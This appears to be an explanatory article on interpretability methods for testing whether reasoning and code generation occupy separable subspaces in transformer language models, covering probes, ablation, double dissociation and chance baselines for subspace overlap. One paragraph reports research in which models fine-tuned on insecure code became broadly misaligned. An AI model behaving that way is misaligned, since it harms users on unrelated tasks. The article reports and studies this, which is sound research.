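# Are reasoning and code generation separate inside transformer language models? Methods and evidence

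## What does it mean to say that reasoning and code generation are separate?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The same model can work through a logic puzzle in English and write a working program in Python. Researchers ask whether it uses the same internal computations for both, or whether the two abilities depend on different parts of the model that an experimenter could separate. Anyone with access to a model's weights can test this directly by recording the numbers it computes, changing some of them during a run, and seeing which abilities get worse.

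"Separate" has at least three meanings in this literature, and writing a program usually involves reasoning, so a careless comparison can show either separation or sharing, depending on how it is set up.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (in code, often a bracket, an operator or part of a variable name). It turns each token into a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (Kean and Boix-Adsera, 2026) studied two fairly typical open models, Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers and 4,096 numbers per token, and Gemma-4-12B, which has 48 layers and 3,840 numbers per token.

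Each layer has two parts. Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. A feed-forward block then works on each token by itself, using many hidden units called neurons. Each part adds its output to the token's vector instead of overwriting it, and the running total is the residual stream. (A course page from the Bau Lab, a university research group, credits the idea to Anthropic's post on a mathematical framework for transformer circuits.) For a given input, the vector in the stream at a given layer and token is called an activation, usually written h.

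Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so earlier contributions stay available to later layers. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) works through a small case. After two attention heads have acted, the stream at one token is a sum of eight terms, four for the identities of tokens and four for their positions. The heads copy information into separate subspaces, so a later head can pick out any one term by reading the right subspace. *Talking Heads* reports something similar in trained language models, where features travel from layer to layer through a small part of the stream. Some kinds of information clearly have their own region of the stream, so a whole function, such as deduction, might have one too.

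### Subspaces and projection

A "region" here is a subspace, which is the set of all linear combinations of a few directions in the space of activations. Its rank is the number of independent directions. To extract the part of an activation h that lies in the subspace, we replace h with UUᵀh, where the columns of the matrix U are directions that span the subspace, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The product Uᵀh measures how far h extends along each direction, and multiplying by U rebuilds a vector from only those measurements.

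As an example, take an activation with three numbers instead of 4,096, h = (2, 1, 5), and a single direction, u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The measurement is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 2. The projection is 2u = (1.2, 1.6, 0), and the remainder is h − 2u = (0.8, −0.6, 5). To test retention, an experimenter passes on only the projection and checks whether the model can still do the task. Passing on only the remainder is an ablation, which tests whether the model can do the task without the subspace. Real experiments often project around an average activation μ, so that h becomes μ + UUᵀ(h − μ). The removed components then take their average values instead of zero, which might be a very unusual value for them.

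Because u mixes the first two coordinates, setting the first coordinate to zero would remove only part of what lies along u and would also damage the remainder. For the same reason, a function can have its own subspace even when no single neuron is specialised for it, as Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*.

### Decodable, distinct, separable

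In its weakest sense, the claim that a model "represents reasoning and code separately" means that information about each can be decoded from the model's activations. Researchers usually test this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a frozen model's activations to predict a label, such as "this problem requires deduction". If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

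Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, in which every closing bracket must match the most recently opened one. A probe could read the nesting depth from the residual stream, with a correlation of about 0.67 on the harder versions of the task, but ablating the depth directions on those versions did not reduce accuracy. The models needed the attention link from the closing bracket back to its partner. Blocking that link cut accuracy on long-distance matches by 0.967 on a scale of 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 for a randomly chosen link. Further interventions indicated that depth does help to compute the link. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) describes the same gap between decodability and causal use in a much larger model,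 Qwen3 14B. The category a word belongs to was often decodable, but the directions that encoded it had little effect on the model's predictions.

A model can also use information that a probe fails to recover. In vision models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that probes recovered little about the count from middle-layer activations, yet swapping those activations changed the model's answer.

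A second, geometric meaning is that the two functions use different directions. Researchers usually measure this with the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. But in a space this large, almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of size 1/√4096, or about 0.016. A cosine near zero between a "reasoning" direction and a "code" direction is therefore what one would expect if both were noise. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) acknowledges this about its own near-perpendicular directions for different human languages, and instead examines which pairs depart from the pattern. Overlap is often more informative. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports cosines of 0.14 to 0.35 among directions for six moral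 foundations. Although these values are small, they are well above the chance level of about zero, which points to a shared component.

A geometric pattern in a model's activations can be real but have little effect on the output in the layers where it is clearest. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) studied how models represent numbers on either side of a change in digit count, such as 99 and 100. The boundary was clearest in layers 16 to 27, but patching activations along the relevant direction there shifted the model's confidence by only 0.01 to 0.06. In layers 5 and 8, where the pattern was still forming, the shift reached 0.621.

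The strong meaning, probably the one most people have in mind, is functional separation, which means that one can disrupt either reasoning or code generation while largely sparing the other. The standard test is double dissociation, which comes from neurology. It requires that removing one component harms the first function but not the second, and that removing a different component does the reverse.

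Evidence that two abilities are separate should include both halves of a double dissociation: damage that impairs the first ability but spares the second, and damage that does the reverse. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) describes people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all language but can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems. Alone, this single dissociation leaves open the possibility that language is more fragile and fails first under any damage. Patients with the opposite pattern would rule that out. The same reasoning applies to a model. If ablating one subspace reduced accuracy on deduction from 90% to chance and left simple programming intact, the subspace might serve deduction, or deduction might be so fragile that any comparable damage would have had the same effect. If ablating a different subspace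 ruined programming but left deduction at 90%, fragility couldn't explain both results, though how much a double dissociation proves still depends on the tasks and how much was ablated.

Orthogonal subspaces are neither necessary nor sufficient for functional separation. Saha and colleagues train their method to put two functions into non-overlapping blocks of coordinates, so the blocks are distinct by construction, and only an ablation can show whether the model uses them separately. Their most permissive search also allows the two subspaces to be non-orthogonal, and functions can be separable even when the angle between their subspaces is well below 90 degrees.

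### Reasoning, reading code and writing code

In this debate, reasoning means combining pieces of information to reach a conclusion that the input does not state. For example, if a match is off whenever it rains, and the match is on, then it isn't raining. Recall, by contrast, depends on whether the model has the answer stored.

Code comprehension means working out what a given program does, and researchers usually test it by asking for the program's output. *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions* (Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two parts of this task, interpreting the program's text and carrying out the operations it describes. To predict the output of a program that sums the first three elements of an array, a reader must understand the notation and add three numbers. The researchers gave programmers in a brain scanner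 the same problems either as code or as ordinary sentences, which changed the notation but kept the operations constant. The brain's multiple demand network, which is active in maths, logic and other demanding tasks, responded more strongly to the code, while the language network responded more strongly to the sentences. *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference* likewise found that the brain regions used for reading code overlap with those used for formal logic.

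Nobody in either experiment wrote a program. Work on language models has also largely focused on code comprehension. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) groups code with arithmetic and logic under "formal reasoning", but its code tasks test comprehension. We can't assume that results about understanding code also apply to writing it.

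Code generation means writing a program that meets a specification, and for any problem that isn't routine it contains reasoning, because the writer has to work out a method before there is anything to write down. Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026), in *Idea First, Code Later*, put numbers on the two components. They gave 19 models 83 problems from programming contests, once with the problem alone and once with an expert's prose explanation of the algorithm. The explanation raised the average share of problems solved from 23.2% to 37.7%, and took GPT-5 from 67.5% to 83.1%. Many of the original failures, then, were failures to find a method. But most attempts still failed with a correct method in hand, and on the hardest third of the problems the average only went from 8.0% to 16.5%. Turning a method into correct and efficient code is a skill of its own. (Newer models would score higher,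 but the two components would still be there.)

Researchers can even assign the components to different models. *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had one model write a plan in prose and another write the program. Of 44 mixed pairs, 27 did at least as well as the corresponding single model doing both jobs. Qwen3.8-27B solved 71.05% of the problems in the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench when it followed plans from GPT-5.6-Sol, a much larger model, while GPT-5.6-Sol solved 66.86% following its own plans.

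This result shows that one model can pass a plan to another as text. That would be true even if every model used the same neurons for planning and coding, so the result isn't evidence that the two are separate inside a model. The coding model also sees the original problem, so it can still do some reasoning of its own.

### Four kinds of task

If algorithmic programming contains reasoning, then comparing "reasoning tasks" with "coding tasks" changes two things at once. The remedy is to cross them, so that the need for reasoning varies independently of the form of the output:

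| | Little reasoning needed | Reasoning needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer in prose** | Prose recall: name the capital of Australia | Prose deduction: work out who sits next to whom from five clues |
| **Answer in code** | Routine code: write a function that opens a file and prints each line | Algorithmic code: write a program that finds the cheapest delivery route under unusual constraints |

Routine code is the easiest condition for studies to neglect, and the most informative. Writing it requires syntax, indentation and library names but hardly any thought about method. A subspace that matters for routine code and not for prose recall is therefore a plausible candidate for one that handles code writing itself. Without routine code in the design, a study can't distinguish a subspace for writing code from a subspace for solving hard problems.

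The columns are less clearly separated than the rows, because whether a task needs reasoning depends on the model as well as the task. A model that has seen a famous algorithm many times in training can reproduce it from memory, which moves the task from the right-hand column to the left. The algorithmic problems therefore have to be new to the model.

### Three hypotheses

Suppose an experimenter finds a "reasoning" subspace by contrasting prose deduction with prose recall, and a "code" subspace by contrasting routine code with prose recall. The expected effect of removing each subspace depends on how the model is organised.

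On the *shared reasoning* hypothesis, the model has one stock of reasoning machinery, which it uses whatever the form of the answer, and separate machinery for writing code. *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* (2026) explores a relative of this idea, looking for a subspace common to English and symbolic proofs of the same conclusion. On the *form-specific reasoning* hypothesis, the model reasons in one place when it answers in prose and in another when it answers in code. On the *no division* hypothesis, everything draws on the same distributed resources. The search would still return two subspaces, since such searches always return something, but neither would belong to one function. The predictions are:

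| Hypothesis | Subspace removed | Prose recall | Prose deduction | Routine code | Algorithmic code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reasoning | reasoning | holds | falls | holds | falls |
| Shared reasoning | code | holds | holds | falls | falls |
| Form-specific reasoning | reasoning (from prose) | holds | falls | holds | holds |
| Form-specific reasoning | code | holds | holds | falls | falls |
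| No division | either | falls | falls | falls | falls |

Only the cell for algorithmic code after removing a reasoning subspace found on prose distinguishes shared from form-specific reasoning. If the program still works, the model must have either worked out its method outside that subspace or remembered it. The problem has to be new to rule out memory.

Ruling out "no division" is harder than the table suggests, because mild damage tends to impair difficult tasks first. A small, unspecific cut could impair prose deduction and algorithmic code but spare recall and routine code, which is the same pattern that shared reasoning predicts when the reasoning subspace is removed. But if removing the code subspace ruins an easy programming task and leaves a harder deduction intact, difficulty can't explain the result. The double dissociation to look for is therefore between prose deduction and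 *routine* code. Algorithmic code can't serve as one side of it, because both hypotheses with separate code writing predict that removing the code subspace impairs algorithmic code too.

Reasoning and code generation may well be only partly separate in real models. They might share the machinery for simple logic, for example, while loops have a specialised mechanism. Kean and Boix-Adsera similarly consider a common resource, specialised mechanisms and distributed representations as explanations of intelligence in general, and allow that more than one can be partly right.

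### What depends on the answer

Much of what language models now produce is code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at the company as of May 2026. But researchers develop many of their tools for reading and editing a model's internals on ordinary prose. If reasoning is shared between prose and code, a probe that detects a faulty deduction in English has a fair chance of working while the model designs an algorithm. The probe could miss the fault entirely if reasoning is specific to each form, and its results on prose would not reveal the problem.

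Some tools fitted on other material also work on code. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) fitted a steering vector, a fixed direction to add to a model's activations, on mathematics problems. Adding it also improved programming in all four models tested. It raised the share of LiveCodeBench problems that Qwen3-4B-Base solved within eight attempts from 30.47% to 33.47%. This is consistent with mathematics and programming sharing some reasoning, but the programming problems are mostly algorithmic, so the gain could have come from better methods or from better code. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) trained a probe on Wikipedia text to measure the quality of predictions by the small model GPT-2. The probe's signal was stronger on Python (0.539) than on Wikipedia (0.288), and very weak on other web text (0.086). The paper suggests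 that the probe picks up structural features such as closing brackets and matching indentation, which have little to do with reasoning.

Training on code can also affect a model's prose. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained models to write insecure code and saw disturbing behaviour on subjects unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces this spread to a subspace that exists before the training starts; projecting it out of the residual stream throughout that training cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. So at least one thing inside these models affects both code and prose. It seems to be something like character, though, and a model could have the same character in everything it writes while still working out proofs and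 programs in different places.

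## How are candidate subspaces found and compared?

To remove a "reasoning subspace" from a model, or measure its angle to a "code subspace", researchers first have to find the subspaces involved. They usually start with two sets of texts that differ in the ability they require, such as deduction problems and recall questions written in the same style of English prose. They run the model on both sets and record the activation vector h at one layer and one token, often the last token of the prompt. The methods below compute different things from these vectors, so they can return quite different subspaces from the same data.

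### Directions from labelled examples

The simplest method subtracts the mean activation on one set of prompts from the mean on another. For example, if μ₁ is the mean on deduction problems and μ₀ the mean on recall questions, the direction is Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀, usually scaled to length 1. The method needs only labelled examples, and a few dozen may be enough. But the direction includes every average difference between the two sets, so if the deduction problems are longer, it will partly encode length. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case, a sentiment direction extracted from Yoruba text. At layer 2 of one model, separate halves of the data gave nearly the same direction (a cosine of 0.943), but that direction was almost identical to one for sentence length (a cosine of 0.997).

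A logistic probe is a linear probe that estimates the probability that an activation came from a deduction problem as p = 1/(1 + exp(−(w·h + b))). Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, normally with a penalty that keeps w small, and w is then used as the direction. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) calculates w directly as Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Σ is the covariance matrix within the classes, which records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) explains that this direction maximises the variance between the classes relative to the variance within them. A logistic probe with plenty of data finds the same direction if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance.

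LDA and the mean difference can give very different directions. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is on average 2 higher on deduction problems, and the second is unrelated to deduction. The coordinates share some noise, so Σ has variances of 2 and 1 and a covariance of 1. The mean difference is (2, 0), but LDA gives (2, −2) because subtracting the second coordinate cancels the shared noise. The two directions are 45 degrees apart, and half of the LDA weight is on the coordinate unrelated to deduction.

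The direction that classifies best can be a poor one to ablate. Projecting out the mean difference leaves only the second coordinate, whose average is the same for deduction and recall. Projecting out the LDA direction leaves (h₁ + h₂)/2 in both coordinates, and the class averages still differ by 1 in each.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls a probe direction a filter, because it reads a concept out, and the mean difference a pattern, because it is the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. Sadeghi and Becker tested directions between the two by computing (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ for different values of λ, where Σ is the covariance and Δμ is the mean difference. A large λ gives almost exactly the mean difference, and a small one gives more weight to the covariance. (Some λ is needed when there are fewer examples than coordinates,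 because Σ then has no inverse.) For truthfulness and sentiment, the directions that worked best for steering (adding the direction to the activations) were closer to the mean difference than those that worked best for classification in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

The choice of method sometimes makes little difference. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports average cosines of 0.98 and 0.99 between logistic and mean-difference directions for compassion in two models, but only 0.80 for honesty in the Qwen model, where the two classes were harder to separate. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) proves that LDA and the mean difference give the same direction exactly when Δμ is an eigenvector of Σ, which means that noise along Δμ is uncorrelated with noise in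 every perpendicular direction.

Another problem with fitted probes is that many different weight vectors can fit the training labels perfectly when there are fewer examples than coordinates. Which one the fit produces then depends on the sample and the penalty. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) describes a probe that predicted 26 magnitudes from 4,096 coordinates. It fitted perfectly at every layer, so the quality of the fit couldn't be used to choose a layer. Said and colleagues computed directions from separate halves of their data and found that mean differences agreed better than logistic weights in all 23 usable comparisons. Good classification didn't guarantee agreement. In one model, the Yoruba sentiment directions from the two halves had an average cosine of 0.101, while a probe at the same layer classified 62.5% of new examples correctly.

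### From one direction to several

The differences between C class means span at most C − 1 dimensions, so two classes give only a line. Finding a larger subspace requires more classes or a method that uses individual examples.

*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) labelled passages of models' mathematical reasoning with eight operations, such as recall, deduction and arithmetic. It reduced each activation to 128 dimensions, then to seven with LDA. In this subspace, the direction for each operation ran from the mean of all other passages to the mean of its own. On new passages from Qwen3-8B, these directions separated the operations with an AUROC of 0.937, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Class means without LDA scored 0.938, so LDA's correction for noise contributed little here. A classifier given only the words of each passage scored 0.849,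 so a good part of what such a subspace captures could be vocabulary.

The reduction to 128 dimensions used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. PCA can also build a subspace directly from class means, or centroids. The experimenter subtracts the overall mean from each centroid, stacks the results as the rows of a matrix, and keeps its first k right singular vectors. Yuan and Su's concept-centroid subspace for reasoning is built this way. The method ignores variation within classes and finds the largest differences between them, so if some classes are in Python and others in English, the first component will probably encode notation. The *Weber's Law* paper guards against this by requiring a correlation above 0.80 between the first component of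 its 26 centroids and the logarithm of the magnitude.

PCA can be applied to the differences in activations between matched pairs of texts. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) did this for five kinds of refusal, such as refusing harmful requests and refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*. They paired prompts that elicit refusal with matched prompts that elicit compliance, subtracted the activations, centred the differences and kept two components. Centring removes the average difference, so these components describe how the differences vary and may miss what they have in common.

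At first the five subspaces looked very similar. Much of the similarity came from the decision to refuse, which all five involved. After the researchers projected out the two components most correlated with that decision, the overlaps varied far more. Subspaces for reasoning and code could look similar for the same kind of reason. For example, both kinds of task, unlike recall questions, tend to call for a long and careful answer.

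Sparse autoencoders can find directions without labels by approximating each activation h as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. An encoder computes feature values f = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as ĥ = W_d f + b_d. Training minimises the error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty that keeps most feature values at zero. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, and an experimenter can use the span of the columns whose features are more active on deduction than on recall as a candidate reasoning subspace. Training requires a great many activations, and it favours directions that rebuild activations accurately from few features. These may or may not be the ones the model uses to reason, so a supposed reasoning feature might just respond to the word "therefore".

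The remaining option is to train the subspace itself. Some researchers build an intervention into the training objective, as *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) does to find subspaces for the variables in a calculation. Others use minimal pairs, which are inputs that share one property and differ in another.

### Neurons, rotations and linear maps

Saha and colleagues train subspaces in both recurrent networks and pretrained models, and ask how flexible a transformation has to be before two functions come apart. They multiply the activation by a matrix Q and divide the result z = Qh into three blocks of coordinates: z_A for one function, z_B for the other, and a remainder for everything else. Q belongs to one of three families, each of which contains the one before:

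- A **permutation** only reorders the neurons. If this is enough, each function has its own neurons.
- An **orthogonal** matrix rotates the space and preserves all lengths and angles. If this is enough, the functions occupy perpendicular subspaces.
- An **invertible** matrix can also stretch and shear the space, within a limit on how unevenly it stretches. If only this works, the subspaces are separate but not perpendicular.

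Suppose two neurons carry two quantities, a and b, with h = a(1, 0) + b(0.6, 0.8). Reordering the neurons can't separate a from b, because the first neuron responds to both. Rotation can't either, because it preserves the angle between the two directions, which aren't perpendicular (their cosine is 0.6). But an invertible map can compute z_A = h₁ − 0.75h₂, which equals a, and z_B = 1.25h₂, which equals b. Setting z_A to zero and applying the inverse map removes a and leaves b unchanged.

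For the recurrent networks, which update an internal state step by step as inputs arrive, the researchers trained Q together with two linear readouts, f_A and f_B. They minimized L(f_A(z_A), y_A) + L(f_B(z_B), y_B) + λL_reg. The first two terms are small when each block is enough to produce the right outputs y for its own task, and the third keeps Q within its family.

They then zeroed one block at every time step and measured accuracy on both tasks. Their double dissociation index takes the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy and subtracts the larger of the two unintended drops, with negative results counted as zero. In one experiment, a network received noisy evidence about motion and colour, along with a cue that told it which to report. Removing the motion block cut accuracy on motion from 87.2% to 50.8%, about chance, and on colour to 83.6%. Removing the colour block cut colour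 from 87.2% to 55.8% and motion to 84.6%. The index is therefore 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. (It couldn't go much above 0.37 here, since guessing already gives 50%.)

The main experiment used networks of 256 neurons that had learned 11 tasks. The researchers chose two tasks that share no computation. One was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other was to report the stronger of two stimuli. They also compared two activation functions, which determine a neuron's output: softplus, which is always positive, and tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1.

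| Level of separation | Opposite direction / stronger stimulus, softplus | Opposite direction / stronger stimulus, tanh | Motion / colour, tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 | near 0 |
| After rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 | near 0 |
| After an invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

In the tanh networks, assigning neurons to tasks by how specialised they were gave an index of 0.00, and a more thorough search for the best assignment reached only 0.08. Rotation raised it to 0.37 and an invertible map to 0.47. A study that looked only at neurons would have wrongly concluded that these networks don't separate the two tasks at all. (The small fall from 0.73 to 0.70 in the softplus networks must come from an imperfect search, since every rotation is also an invertible map. Differences of that size probably mean little.)

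The learned maps' flexibility alone doesn't explain why they could split the motion and colour networks. In a control analysis, these maps averaged 0.261, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with the same amount of stretching and 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled targets. The method also did not separate tasks that overlap. When one task was the other with an added memory delay, the best index was 0.052 in softplus networks and 0.000 in tanh networks.

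Prose deduction and algorithmic code probably overlap in a similar way, which is another reason to use routine code when testing for a double dissociation.

The evidence from language models is much weaker. According to the abstract, syntax and semantics dissociate "under subspace ablation", but the researchers didn't ablate anything in the language models and relied only on nearest-neighbour retrieval.

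Q was trained to place a sentence close to its paraphrase in the semantic block and close to sentences with the same grammatical template in the syntactic block. The loss for each block has the form −log[exp(s⁺/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)], where s⁺ is the similarity between the sentence and its partner, the sⱼ are its similarities to other sentences, and τ is a constant. Each block was then tested by checking which sentences were nearest to each other in it. In GPT-2 XL, the syntactic block's relative advantage at finding a sentence with the same structure was 0.00 after permutation, 0.85 after rotation and 0.95 after an invertible map. The semantic block's relative advantage at finding a paraphrase was 0.00, 0.48 and 0.79, respectively.

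Syntax and meaning can be decoded from different subspaces, but this doesn't show that they are functionally separate, and the sorting may partly reflect shared words. The paper reports that sentences with the same template rarely have the same token in the same position, yet its ten printed examples of one template all contain "through", "their" and "when". Saha and colleagues name behavioural tests as the natural next step. The motion and colour networks show why such tests are needed. Single directions fitted by regression predicted motion and colour well (R² of 0.77 and 0.76), but removing them changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

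### Measuring similarity

Let the columns of U and V be orthonormal bases for a reasoning subspace and a code subspace. Principal angles describe how the two subspaces are oriented relative to each other. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. The cosines of these angles are the singular values of UᵀV. When both subspaces have dimension k, a common summary is the mean squared cosine, (1/k)‖UᵀV‖², where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. It is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones.

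The individual angles are useful alongside the average, because a mean of 0.1 between two 10-dimensional subspaces could come from one direction they share completely and nine they don't share at all, or from ten moderate angles. The single shared direction might represent something uninteresting, such as answer length.

Principal angles treat every direction in a subspace as equally important, even if activations hardly vary along some of them, and measuring shared variance corrects for this. Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, recorded neurons in monkeys that prepared to reach for a target and then reached. They took the top ten principal components of activity during movement, measured how much of the variance during preparation these captured, and divided by the most that any ten dimensions could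 capture. This alignment index is tr(VᵀCV)/(σ₁ + … + σ₁₀), where C is the covariance during preparation, V contains the ten movement components, and the σᵢ are the largest singular values of C. The index depends on how many components one keeps. *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills* points out that it is trivially 1 if one keeps every dimension, and that with a single component it can be low even when the others are shared.

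Two further measures do not depend on orientation. They test whether inputs that are similar to each other in one set of activations are also similar in the other. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distances between every pair of inputs in each set, then correlates the two sets of distances. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) makes a related comparison. Its linear form is ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), where X and Y hold the two sets of activations, with one row per input and each column's mean subtracted. Both measures require inputs to be matched across the two sets, so comparing prose with code requires each problem in both notations.

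These measures and principal angles can give opposite results without either being wrong. If a model copied the same information into two perpendicular subspaces, the angles would all be 90 degrees and CKA would be 1. Elsayed and colleagues found something like this in motor cortex, where preparation and movement used nearly perpendicular dimensions, but a linear map predicted activity in one subspace from activity in the other. Reasoning in prose and reasoning in code could therefore have high CKA without sharing a subspace, and finding that their subspaces are perpendicular would not show that their contents are unrelated.

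### The overlap expected by chance

These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline. For two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space, the expected mean squared cosine is k/d. Each of the k² entries of UᵀV is the dot product of two random unit vectors. The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, so the square of each dot product averages 1/d. The squared entries therefore add up to k²/d on average, and dividing by k gives k/d.

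Two random 10-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space have an expected overlap of 10/4096, or about 0.0024. A typical principal angle between them is about 87 degrees, and even the smallest of the ten is usually around 85. Random subspaces, like random single directions, are nearly orthogonal, so an overlap of 0.003 between a reasoning subspace and a code subspace is no evidence of separation. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found a similar pattern in sparse-autoencoder features with no particular relation. It picked 100 features at random in each layer, excluding those that are active most often, and found median angles near 90 degrees between layers.

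The overlap expected by chance rises with the dimensions of the subspaces. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that for subspaces of dimensions p and q in a d-dimensional space, it is max(p, q)/d when overlap is averaged over the min(p, q) principal angles. That paper trained autoencoders on Llama-3.1-8B with different random seeds and compared the subspaces spanned by one cluster of features. Their overlap was 0.601, but chance alone would give 0.311 because the subspaces are large, with the cluster spanning 935 dimensions in one run.

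Random subspaces look more similar under CKA than under principal angles, because CKA compares activations that come from the same inputs through the same model. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), random low-rank subspaces were nearly orthogonal, with an average principal angle of 88.7 degrees, while CKA between activations in a probe's subspace and in a random one reached about 0.2.

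Overlap between subspaces can also easily exceed the k/d baseline expected by chance. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that four-dimensional persona subspaces from different domains, such as medicine and code, overlapped by 0.513 on average, 657 times the chance value of 0.00078. But subspaces for writing style, extracted the same way, overlapped even more, by 0.801.

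### Building a fair baseline

The k/d calculation assumes that a random direction is equally likely to point anywhere. But real activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along most, and subspaces extracted from them tend to lie where the variation is. If all the variance were spread evenly over 40 directions, two random 10-dimensional subspaces within that region would overlap by 10/40, or 0.25. An observed overlap of 0.1 would then suggest sharing when compared with the naive baseline, which it exceeds about 40 times over, but separation when compared with the more realistic baseline of 0.25.

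The participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², estimates the effective number of directions in which activations vary. Here λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component, so equal variance in 40 directions gives 40 and one dominant direction gives about 1. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, measured it in models whose activations have thousands of coordinates. It ranged from about 27 to 97 at tokens in the text of a request, but only from about 9 to 15 at the control token just before the model's answer. Many researchers record activations at that control token, where two unrelated 10-dimensional subspaces would almost inevitably overlap.

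To get a baseline, Elsayed and colleagues estimated the covariance of the recorded activity, drew random sets of ten dimensions according to it, and computed the alignment index for each pair of sets. The index for the real preparation and movement subspaces was lower than expected from the random draws. This is much better evidence of separation than a value near zero alone, because it shows that the subspaces are less aligned than the covariance of the data would explain.

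The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) compared subspaces, expressed as changes in word probabilities, between models from different families. Their overlap was 0.698, far above the baseline of 0.025 obtained by shuffling the words. But a baseline that kept the size of each word's change and randomised only its direction gave 0.636, leaving only 0.063 to explain. *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (2026) explains that baselines differ in what they preserve. Shuffling each coordinate separately keeps its distribution but destroys correlations between coordinates, while drawing from a normal distribution with the same covariance keeps the correlations but not each coordinate's distribution. A result that exceeds only the shuffled baseline may therefore reflect just the covariance.

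Matching the covariance fails in some models because a few coordinates are so large that nearly all random draws point the same way. When Reblitz-Richardson drew pairs of random directions in this way, the 95th percentile of their cosine was 0.26 in OLMo-3, 0.90 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.995 in Qwen2.5-7B, which is too high for any measured similarity to stand out. The main remedy is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation and repeat the extraction, which raised the participation ratio in the Qwen model from 1.0 to 39. Rescaling also changes the angles, so whether two directions are perpendicular depends on the choice of coordinates, and a study should state which it used.

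For reasoning and code, a fair comparison might go like this:

1. Record activations for both kinds of task at the same layer and the same sort of token, and standardise the coordinates if a few of them dominate.
2. Draw perhaps 1,000 pairs of random subspaces from the pooled covariance, with the same ranks as the real ones, and compute their overlaps. This gives the floor.
3. Extract the reasoning subspace twice, from separate halves of the problems, and do the same for code. The overlap between halves gives the ceiling.
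4. Compare contrasts that ought to be related, such as deduction in two different subjects. If even these don't rise above the floor, the measurement can't detect sharing at that layer and token.

Estimation noise limits the cosine one can expect between two directions. Said and colleagues found cosines of only 0.101 to 0.399 between Yoruba sentiment directions from separate halves of the data, compared with 0.737 to 0.870 in English. If a reasoning direction and a code direction each had a cosine of only 0.3 with their own replicates, 0.3 would be the highest cosine one could expect between them, even if the underlying directions were identical.

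Overlap also doesn't reliably predict what removing a subspace will do. Sharma and colleagues projected out the subspace for one kind of refusal and measured the effect on other kinds. Some pairs with high overlap barely affected each other, while some pairs with low overlap affected each other strongly. Removing subspace A also often changed B much more than removing B changed A, which a symmetric measure like the mean squared cosine can't represent.

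## When does a successful probe mislead?

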